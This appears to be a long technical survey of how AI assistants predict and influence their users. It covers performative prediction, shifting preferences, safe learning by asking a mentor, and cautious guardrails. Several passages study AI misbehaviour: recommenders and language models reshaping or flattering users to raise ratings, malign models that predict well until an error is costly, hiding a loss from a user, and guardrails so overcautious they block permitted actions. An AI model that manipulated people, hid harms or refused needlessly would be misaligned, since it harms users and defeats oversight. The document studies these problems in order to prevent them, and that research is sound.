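### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

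In both the conflict between learning and optimising and the diagonal argument about a contrarian user, someone acts on a prediction of their own behaviour. Leike and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A query names a program, an input and a probability p. The oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and "no" if it outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. When the probability of a 1 is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

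Suppose a program asks an oracle whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, and if the oracle always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so both answers would be false. But if the oracle answers "yes" half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where any answer is allowed.

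Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a randomised program can carry out with access to a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to suitable beliefs about the class. It contains the best responses because a player can use the oracle to predict the other players, even when they are using it to predict that player. Players with such beliefs therefore have a grain of truth.

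The convergence result that followed needed repair. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, explain that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that Bayesian players with beliefs over the class come close to an equilibrium in any known repeated game. When the players also have to learn the game, they rely on Thompson sampling, because a purely Bayesian player may never try an action that it wrongly believes to be disastrous.

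These results don't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which requires private payoffs drawn from a continuous range, whereas Wyeth and colleagues' Bayesian players know the game. Players who use Thompson sampling are also not perfectly rational in Foster and Young's sense, because they act on a randomly drawn belief.

The obstacle for a working assistant is that no program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that approach the oracle's true answers, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues contrast this with functions that a program can estimate to any chosen precision, such as an error below 1%. If an assistant has to decide by nine o'clock which half of the day to screen, it can stop the program at nine and use the latest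 value, but that value might be far from the right one. Identification in the limit has the same defect for the learning as a whole, but here the defect also affects each forecast.

The equilibrium results also require every player to reason in the prescribed way using the same oracle, and no salesman reasons like that. Reflective oracles therefore show that mutual prediction is logically possible for a rich class of strategies, but they don't provide a way to achieve it. Researchers still use them to define ideals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two exact copies of such an agent would cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A person and her scheduling assistant are much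 less alike, so her choices need not follow from the assistant's.

### Users who want to be predicted

Foster and Young's main theorem applies to games in which every equilibrium requires both sides to randomise over all their actions. A user and her assistant usually want the same things, so their games tend to have equilibria without randomness. Suppose the assistant can leave urgent messages in email or chat, and the user has time to check only one. If both settle on chat, each has a reason to continue and can correctly predict the other. Acting on these predictions doesn't make them wrong, so the argument behind the theorem doesn't apply to cooperative users.

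A user and an assistant with common interests can still fail to coordinate. Their common interests guarantee that a good convention exists, but they still have to find it. Suppose that on the first day the assistant uses chat while the user checks email. If each always expects the other to repeat the previous day's choice, both switch every day and they never use the same channel.

In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) ask what would make this feasible. They model long collaborations as repeated games with private preferences and make two assumptions about the people in a population. The first is that each person adapts well enough to do nearly as well against any partner as the best single action would have done in hindsight. The second is that any two people, when paired, soon do about as well as they would in some equilibrium that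 no other equilibrium would improve on for both.

Neither assumption is enough alone. People who only adapt can settle into habits that are bad for both sides, and they have no reason to reveal their preferences. If people only cooperate well among themselves, they may respond to a newcomer's first mistake by never cooperating with it again. An assistant would then have to imitate a member of the population perfectly throughout the collaboration, and the data this requires grows exponentially with the collaboration's length.

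With both assumptions, the assistant needs to imitate only at first. It behaves as a human colleague would until it has learned enough about the user's preferences, and then commits to a way of acting that serves her well once she adapts to it. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin bound how far she falls short of a good equilibrium. One term in the bound reflects imperfect imitation after learning from K recorded collaborations, and it is at most

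N^(2(τ+1)) × |Θ| × τ² × log K / K,

where N is the number of actions, |Θ| the number of possible preference types and τ the number of rounds of imitation. With two actions, ten types and five rounds, this term falls to 0.1 only after about 200 million recorded collaborations. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula is an upper bound. But the records must also state each party's private preferences, which is exactly the information that records of behaviour tend to lack.

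### Retraining on behaviour that the model has shaped

A user doesn't need a model of the assistant to be changed by it. Imagine that the assistant estimates how many evening calls a week she is happy to take and schedules that many. Evening calls then start to seem normal to her, so the number she is happy with rises to

1 + 0.5 × (the assistant's current estimate).

Without the assistant, she would be happy with one evening call a week. The assistant starts with an estimate of 0 and regularly retrains on her latest preference. Its estimate rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and tends to 2. At 2 the estimate is exactly right, because she is now happy with two calls a week. No one could tell from the record of errors that the assistant has doubled the number.

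If we replace 0.5 with 1.2, the estimates are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they grow without limit. In practice, the number of evenings in a week would cap them. If she has only five working evenings, both the estimate and her preference end up at five, and the assistant is again perfectly accurate.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) provide the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its use produces would return the same model. In the first example, an estimate of 2 is stable.

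Their main theorem gives a condition for repeated retraining to reach a stable model. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. Let γ measure how strongly the loss function, which scores the model's errors, curves upward around its minimum, and let β measure how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If

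ε < γ/β,

this factor is below 1, so retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. For squared errors, as in the evening calls, γ and β are equal. The condition then requires an influence below 1, which 0.5 satisfies and 1.2 doesn't. Perdomo and colleagues also show that without the condition retraining can fail to converge at all. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. This is the contrarian user again, and no stable model of her exists.

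*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) surveys later extensions of the theory to influence that builds up over time, several systems that retrain side by side, and users who lose trust after inaccurate predictions. In each case, retraining converges only if the model's effect on the data stays within some limit.

A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest errors once it is in use. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which we can read as a user who accepts 70% of morning requests and 30% of afternoon ones when no system influences her. Suppose that for every ten percentage points a prediction is above or below 50%, her acceptance rate moves a further two points in the same direction. The stable model predicts that she accepts 75% of morning requests, and she does. The model with the smallest expected squared error predicts 83%. This overstates the true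 rate, which is then about 77%, but it makes her behaviour more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. A system that minimises its errors after deployment can thus reduce those errors by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that for suitable loss functions the two models are close if the influence is weak, so this incentive matters most when the system affects people strongly.

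### What survives strong influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that strong influence is the normal case, and that retraining can still recover the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. One remedy is a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, the retraining rule for the evening calls becomes

new estimate = (1 + b × old estimate) / (1 + δ),

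where b is the strength of the influence. This converges whenever the size of b is below 1 + δ. With b = 1.2 and a penalty of 1, the estimates settle at 1.25 instead of growing without limit. Penalties of this kind normally help a model generalise from limited data, but here they limit the feedback.

Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to separate the user's original preference from the assistant's influence. In the first example, the estimates 0, 1 and 1.5 rise by 1 and then by 0.5, so the influence is 0.5/1, or 0.5. Subtracting half the previous estimate from the latest one gives 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, the number of calls she would have wanted without the assistant.

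This calculation is useful because the assistant's accuracy doesn't reveal the influence. But it assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. If a promotion had raised the user's own preference from 1 to 1.3 before the last round, the third estimate would have been 1.8, and the same calculation would have put the influence at 0.8. Hardt acknowledges that when effects vary over time, isolating the influence from successive changes requires further assumptions. His basic results also assume enough data to determine the average outcome exactly in every round, which one user's evenings can't provide.

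Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers. He suggests that even if clicks are 90% due to an item's position on the page and only 10% due to its quality, repeated retraining will still come to rank items by quality. This holds if the influence is equally strong for every item. Suppose it isn't, and a user would originally accept an average of 1 evening call and 0.6 weekend calls, with an influence of 0.5 on evenings and 0.8 on weekends. Retraining tends to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 for evenings and 0.6/(1 − 0.8) = 3 for weekends. The assistant would predict that she prefers weekend calls, and by then she would, although she originally preferred evening calls. Hardt's own formulas for unequal influence allow such distortions, because each prediction settles at its own multiple of the original preference.

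### Which preferences should count

An assistant can know that the user once wanted one evening call and now wants two, and still not know how many it should schedule. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant aims for her future satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health, and she may end up truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

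Carroll and colleagues extend the usual formal model for reinforcement learning by adding a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which determines her reward function and can change in response to the system's actions. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but they turn him into a believer, who rates it at 100. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives them loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so its total is positive from the third step onwards. A system that maximises only his initial ratings would not show him the theories. But if Bob had started out as a believer, a system maximising his initial ratings would work to keep him one, even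 if he later came to doubt.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can prevent her from changing her mind |
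| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, counting only the next step | Less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it |
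| Unambiguous improvement | All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | May allow only inaction |

Ignoring a person's later preferences doesn't remove a system's incentive to change them. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even though he is unhappy.

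Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A shorter horizon removes influence that is rewarded only later, but clickbait is rewarded immediately, and the resulting loss of trust appears only over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that a system maximising real-time reward will change a person once it plans far enough ahead, if the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run.

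They also match these objectives to current practice, though the match depends on simplifications. Recommender systems trained on engagement come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished responses resembles final reward, because people judge the responses after being affected by them. On this reading, flattery is one way for a model to influence people before they judge its response.

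Some of this influence may be good. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which a pupil dislikes at first and later loves, the numbers can stay the same, but most people would reverse their verdict. Carroll and colleagues likewise conclude from their own alternative stories that the right objective may not be identifiable from the formal structure of a case. More data about what the person prefers at each stage wouldn't help, because the model already contains all of it. The choice of objective has to come from outside the evidence, as do the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour.

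Objectives that refer to what the person would have preferred without the system also need a baseline. Hardt's calculation could provide one for the evening calls if the influence were constant and her own preference were stable. For most users, nobody will know how their preferences would have developed, especially once an assistant has arranged their weeks for several years.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that optimal behaviour can be defined definitively when preferences change, but they point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without such a definition. Some actions pass the strictest test in the table. The user who wanted one evening call and the user who now wants two would probably both be glad if the assistant moved a call that clashed with a hospital appointment. They would disagree about whether it should accept a second evening call, and predicting either preference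 more accurately would not settle that.

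## Asking for help while learning

An assistant that doesn't know whether to accept a second evening call can ask the user. It can then learn what to do from her answer, without booking the call and waiting for her reaction. For irreversible actions, such as declining an operation, asking may be the only safe way to learn. Researchers have proved how much protection asking gives and how many questions it takes, under assumptions about the person who answers.

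### Small average risks and near-certain disaster

Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at each request. Its chance of handling 10,000 requests without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴, even though an average risk of 1% may look acceptable.

An average that vanishes doesn't solve the problem. If the risk at request t is 1/(t + 1), the average over 10,000 requests is below 0.1% and keeps falling towards zero. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

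1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × 10,000/10,001 = 1/10,001.

For this reason, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies payoffs, whereas most of learning theory adds them. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the overall chance of avoiding it. The learner's total regret is the product for a mentor with a fixed policy minus the learner's own product, and it has to approach zero as the planned number of rounds, T, grows. Total regret can shrink over a longer run because the learner knows T in advance and takes smaller risks when T is larger.

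In each round, the learner sees an input, such as a meeting request, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. For the scheduling assistant, the mentor could be the user. The learner never observes the payoffs. If a reply turns out well, nobody finds out whether it had a 1% or a 10% chance of ending in disaster. A learner could match the mentor by always asking, so the share of rounds in which it asks must also approach zero.

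The learner can apply an answer to similar inputs. Each input is a point in a space with n dimensions, and Plaut and colleagues assume that for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where m(x) is the mentor's action for input x and μ is the payoff. If L is 0.1 and two requests are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's answer to one for the other adds at most a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the system represents its inputs. A hospital's offer of an operation and its invitation to a feedback session may have the same sender, hour and length, so a representation built from those features would put them dangerously close together.

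### Too few questions

Even with this assumption, a learner that rarely asks for help is not safe in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The result holds even if the inputs are independent random draws and the learner knows L and every input in advance.

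Suppose a million requests are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with L = 1 and at most 1,000 questions. Their construction divides the line into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two possible replies is completely safe. The other reply is harmless at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the most that L allows.

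An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the assistant has to guess in at least 9,000 of them. It sends about 450,000 wrong replies with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding one is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of requests. With only 500 sections, the assistant could ask about every one. With a million, each wrong reply would carry so little risk that the total risk would stay moderate.

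This worst case requires a mentor whose safe reply can switch independently in thousands of places. If the number of sections can grow without limit, the class of such mentors has infinite VC dimension. Most users are probably more regular than these mentors.

### Limiting the number of mistakes and the cost of each

If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable by ordinary standards, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm makes both the total regret and the share of questions approach zero. The result holds if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which caps the mistakes on any sequence, or a finite VC dimension, which is enough for learning from random examples. In the VC case, the inputs must also be smoothed, which means an adversary can choose a distribution for each input but can't concentrate it too heavily on any small region. This rules out the adversary who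 places every request inside the shrinking gap around a user's threshold.

For a user who either accepts or declines, the algorithm works like this:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
2. At each request, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability, and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. If no such question comes up, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and look up its reply.
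4. Compare the request with earlier ones that prompted a question at this step and to which the mentor gave that same reply. If none is close enough, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, send the reply.

The weights limit how many mistakes the assistant makes, and the comparison limits how much each mistake adds to the risk of catastrophe. If the assistant makes 200 mistakes and each adds at most 1 in 100,000, the total added risk is at most 0.2%.

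The comparison also protects the user when every remaining profile wrongly predicts that she would refuse the hospital's offer of an operation. The assistant still asks her, unless she has already refused something very similar.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. With n dimensions and T requests, and ignoring other factors, regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, while the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For ten dimensions and a million requests, that is about 720,000 questions. Halving the factor T^(−1/21) in the regret bound takes about two million times as many requests.

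Some assumption about similarity is unavoidable. Without one, any departure from the mentor's choice might be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs. Their algorithm can run without a value for L, but a designer needs L and the other constants in the bound to promise a particular level of risk by a particular date.

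### Replies that change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the learner with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, even if the learner's own actions produced that sequence. For example, if an assistant offends a client so badly that he never writes again, the comparison does not count the lost future business against the assistant.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the learner with the mentor when each faces the consequences of its own actions. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner has no information about which is which. Under the same-sequence comparison, a learner in Hell counts as perfect from then on, because no action there would do better. Under the new comparison, it falls further behind the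 mentor in every round. No learner can solve the problem alone, but asking the mentor once is enough to identify the right action.

They prove that a learner's average regret and its rate of asking for help can both approach zero in such environments, even with infinitely many possible situations and no resets. The proof starts with a learner that receives the right answer in every round and adapts it to learn from answers to occasional random questions. Adding the similarity comparison then makes it avoid catastrophe. Finally, they show that any learner with this protection also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Over T rounds, its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model, where payoffs add up. Since the regret in the catastrophe model approaches zero, the regret in reward grows more slowly than T.

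The last step works because the learner never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. This includes functions that measure how likely an action is to lead somewhere the mentor would not have gone.

The 2025 paper describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use. The algorithm has to measure similarity perfectly, and with many dimensions the bounds on regret and on the number of questions grow only slightly more slowly than T. It is also guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor.

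Kosoy (2019) shows in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can do better than the person it asks for help. The advisor only has to be "sane", meaning that they never enter a trap (a state that permanently reduces what anyone can achieve) and that they choose the best action with at least some small probability. An erratic user who never does anything irreparable could qualify.

Kosoy's learner keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It takes an action by itself only if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the same situation. A sane advisor takes only safe actions, so the action is safe if the true hypothesis is still on the list. When the learner doesn't act by itself, it delegates the decision to the advisor and watches what happens, so it can learn from the advisor which actions are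 safe and from the results which are best.

The sets of hypotheses, states and actions must all be finite, and the worst-case regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power of 3/2. For 1,024 hypotheses, even with the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound is uninformative unless the learner plans over more than 10¹⁸ rounds.

### An imitator that underestimates every action

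*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) requires no measure of similarity. Its imitator starts with a prior over a countable class of models of a demonstrator, who has the mentor's role. Each model assigns probabilities to the demonstrator's next action, and these probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far.

At each step, the imitator ranks the models by posterior probability. It keeps each model whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

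Suppose three models remain, and they predict that the user would accept a request with probability 90%, 80% and 60%. The assistant takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, and asks the user the rest of the time. It therefore accepts with probability 60%, declines with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. As the models' predictions get closer, it asks less often.

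Let w be the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator keeps the true model at every step. While it does, it gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action the demonstrator would never take. If the user would never decline a medical appointment and α is a thousandth of w, the chance that the assistant ever declines one is at most one in a thousand. This protection starts with the first request, as safe adaptation requires.

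The guarantee is much weaker for events that the demonstrator would make unlikely but not impossible. Let p be the probability of some event within the first t steps if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true model is still among those it keeps, is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s / 27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3)s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³,

where s = (number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

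This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two possible replies, 1,024 equally likely models, an α of w/100 and 10,000 requests, it drops below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10 to the power of minus 750 million. The bound also assumes that an action has the same effects whoever takes it. This assumption fails if, for example, a colleague takes offence at replies from software but not at the same words from the user.

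s also limits how often the imitator asks questions, since the expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is at most s. Questions therefore become rare, although they may never stop. In Cohen and colleagues' simulation, the imitator needed far fewer questions than the theorem allows. It chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the agent it was imitating. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 questions per run across 20 runs, and no client left. In this simulation, s is above 10⁵⁰. But the starting models included the true one, which is hard to ensure for a real travel agent.

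### How many questions are unavoidable

Cohen presented the work in an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the number of questions must grow with the inverse of the true model's prior probability.

His example has N equally likely models, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the wrong models rate the same disastrous action as best. On each of the others, a single wrong model labels the right action disastrous. The learner always sees one model that differs from the rest and might be the true one, so the learner has to ask about essentially every decision. The users with limits cause a similar problem for an assistant that may never be wrong. Christiano expected the prior probability of a correct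 model of a human to be so small that its inverse would be an impractically large number of questions.

Cohen conceded that the worst case could require at least this many questions, and that the bound he had proved was even higher. But he considered the example unrealistic because he expected ordinary observations to rule out a large share of the wrong models at once. As long as they do, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the inverse prior. Christiano answered that the argument would then depend mostly on this claim about observations, which needed its own theorem.

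Kosoy sketched a way for the learner to ask fewer questions when the user either accepts or refuses each request and always answers the same way in the same circumstances. The method assumes that the true model has a prior of at least δ, and that the malign models, which predict well until an error would do serious damage, have a combined prior of at most ε. The learner starts by discarding every model whose prior is below δ. At each request, it adds up the priors of the remaining models that predict acceptance, and separately those of the models that predict refusal. It follows the prediction with the larger total if the totals differ by more than ε or if all the remaining models agree, and otherwise asks the user.

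The malign models can't produce a lead of more than ε, so an answer that leads by more than ε would still be ahead without them. While the surviving models' combined prior is far above ε, the learner asks only when they are split almost evenly, so each question removes about half of that prior. After roughly log₂(1/ε) questions, at most about ε/δ models are left, and each further question removes at least one. With ε at one in a thousand and δ at one in a million, the total is around a thousand questions, compared with about a million in Christiano's example.

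Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for people who behave deterministically. He still thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and Kosoy agreed that such a ratio would be a problem. Nobody knows how to measure either number for a real prior over people.

Kosoy also identified a gap in the safety assumption. Actions that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous in sequence if they come from different models. Under one harmless model, the user might skip Monday's blood test and attend Thursday's, while under another she does the reverse. An assistant that follows the first model on Monday and the second on Thursday would have her skip both tests.

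### The person who answers

All of these guarantees depend on the person who answers. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so matching a careless mentor satisfies their theorem. If a user answers 1,000 serious requests, and each reply has a one in a thousand chance of being disastrous, she has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. An assistant can have the same chance of disaster and still have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to deploy the system at all.

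*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a related result for a learner that sees a demonstrator's answers but never the rewards for its own answers. If the demonstrator is always right, the learner's mistakes have the same logarithmic cap as in Kleinberg and colleagues' work on mistake-bounded generation. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible total by G points, the bound on regret becomes proportional to √(G × log N), where N is the number of candidate reward functions. In the worst case, G grows with the number of rounds, so the bound is no longer fixed.

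A mentor also shows what she does, which may differ from what she wants. If she is the employee who cannot refuse her director's early calls, asking her about them more often does not reveal whether she wants to take them.

Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy never changes. Their algorithm stores answers permanently, so if the user declined a treatment last year, it can treat this year's offer as familiar and decline it without asking. One accidental tap on "decline" can have the same effect. Cohen and colleagues' models can account for a user who changes over time or acts partly at random, but only if the model class includes the particular way that user does so.

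The learner must also be given the class of possible policies, and a class rich enough to describe people is hard to search. The number of policies in the algorithm's finite list can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of five, three-dimensional inputs and 10,000 requests, the formula allows about 10²⁵ policies. If the user's true policy is not in the class, the similarity comparison still limits how bad each mistake can be, but the limit on the number of mistakes no longer holds.

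Finally, the mentor has to answer before the assistant acts. A user in a meeting may not see a question for two hours, while the hospital holds its slot for only one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner with no mentor that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining has a reward of zero. Acting has a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative. It changes only gradually as situations get further from a familiar one where acting is known to be good.

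A learner that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. But caution doesn't always prevent high regret. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all in situations so unfamiliar that acting might be worth either 1 or −999 points each time. Acting once could lose 999 points, and never acting could forfeit 1,000. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average regret approaches zero when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It explores only near familiar situations and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm.

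The theorem requires that doing nothing is always safe. It is safe with most invitations to coffee, because the assistant can leave them for the user to answer later. But the hospital's offer of an operation lapses if nobody replies within the hour, so doing nothing has the same result as declining.

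## Acting on the most cautious plausible model, and deferring to the person

An assistant that can't reach its user within the hour has to decide about the hospital's offer from its own beliefs. Suppose it considers two models. In the first, which has a probability of 99%, the hospital will offer another slot, so declining has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm. In the second, which has a probability of 1%, this is the last slot, so declining has a 90% chance of doing serious harm. The average risk, weighted by the models' probabilities, is about 1%. If the designer permits risks of up to 5%, the assistant declines, even though serious harm is likely under the second model.

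The assistant could instead act on the most cautious model that is still plausible. When the user is available, the assistant's uncertainty can also give it a reason to let her overrule it. Researchers have proved results about both ideas, and most of these results assume that the hypothesis class contains the true model.

### Bounding the risk of harm

Bengio and colleagues compare the candidate models, which they call theories, to the members of a committee. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority can outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's.

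Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the bound for independent observations weights each theory by its posterior. The assistant multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the picked theory predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true one, because its posterior is no larger and its product is no smaller. Posterior consistency guarantees that the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior, but nobody can tell when it does, so this bound can't justify declining the offer today.

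The bound for dependent observations applies from the start. It relies on their result that the posterior of the truth is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, which has a short proof. Let p be that posterior, q the probability the truth gives to the user accepting the next request, and m the assistant's own probability, averaged over all its theories. An acceptance multiplies p by q/m, and a refusal multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − m). If the truth is right about q, the expected value of 1/p after the next answer is

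q × m/(pq) + (1 − q) × (1 − m)/(p(1 − q)) = m/p + (1 − m)/p = 1/p.

So 1/p does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale. By a theorem of Jean Ville, a positive supermartingale has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If the chance were higher, an investor could buy a share whose price never rises on average, sell it if it reached that level, and make a profit on average.

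Suppose the truth has a prior of 0.1 and the designer permits a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. If p is the truth's posterior, 1/p starts at 10 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 200, so there is at least a 95% chance that p always stays above 0.005. If the assistant considers every theory with a posterior above 0.005 (there can be at most 199), the truth is then among them, and the highest risk that any of them predicts is at least the true risk. The theory about the last slot has a posterior of 0.01, so the assistant must consider it, and its estimate of 90% blocks the refusal.

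This guarantee covers every request from the first day, however the user's answers depend on one another. However, the designer has to know a lower limit for the prior probability of the true profile, and 0.1 is generous. With 1,024 equally likely profiles, the cutoff is about 1 in 20,000, so every profile can block an action until its posterior falls to a twentieth of its prior.

The class must also include the true theory. If none of the assistant's theories allows for the possibility that an offer lapses, they may all put the risk of declining at one in a thousand, and the highest estimate will be no more accurate than the average.

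### What the caution costs

Bengio and colleagues tested such rules in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list specifies which features earn reward. An action's average reward is the number of its features on the list, and random noise raises or lowers the reward each time. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set near the expected average reward of the best action, an explosion ends the game. The agent favours actions that it expects to earn high rewards, so reward and safety conflict. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk of an explosion is above a chosen limit. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps with each guardrail.

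Even a guardrail that had access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. With a low enough limit, it allowed almost none.

The guardrail based on the bound for dependent data selected theories by the same rule as Cohen and colleagues' imitator, so a smaller α included more of them. It allowed few explosions when α was near 0, but it also rejected almost every action and got little reward, while an α near 1 led to few rejections and frequent explosions. At intermediate settings, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The theorem requires α to be below the permitted chance of failure times the true theory's prior probability, so it gives no guarantee in this game once α exceeds 1/1,024. The intermediate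 settings were probably well above that.

More experience doesn't always make the assistant less cautious. Suppose it has always forwarded requests, and assigns a 1% probability to the theory that the user would be appalled if it declined an invitation by itself. Forwarding more requests won't lower that probability, so with a cutoff of 0.005, the theory will block the assistant from ever declining an invitation by itself. Bengio and colleagues list limiting such overcaution as an open problem, and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions. The rule also fails to choose an action if the theories used predict harm from every available one. In the simulation, the game ended when this happened.

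The definition of harm can be uncertain too. Suppose every lost appointment is a harm under one theory, but only the losses the user reports are harms under another. As long as she reports every loss, the theories can't be told apart from the evidence. If she misses one, the record fits the second theory better. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the cautious rule very probably keeps both theories until she first fails to report a loss. If hiding a loss from her is also harmful under the first theory, the assistant can then avoid hiding one.

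### An agent that assumes the worst

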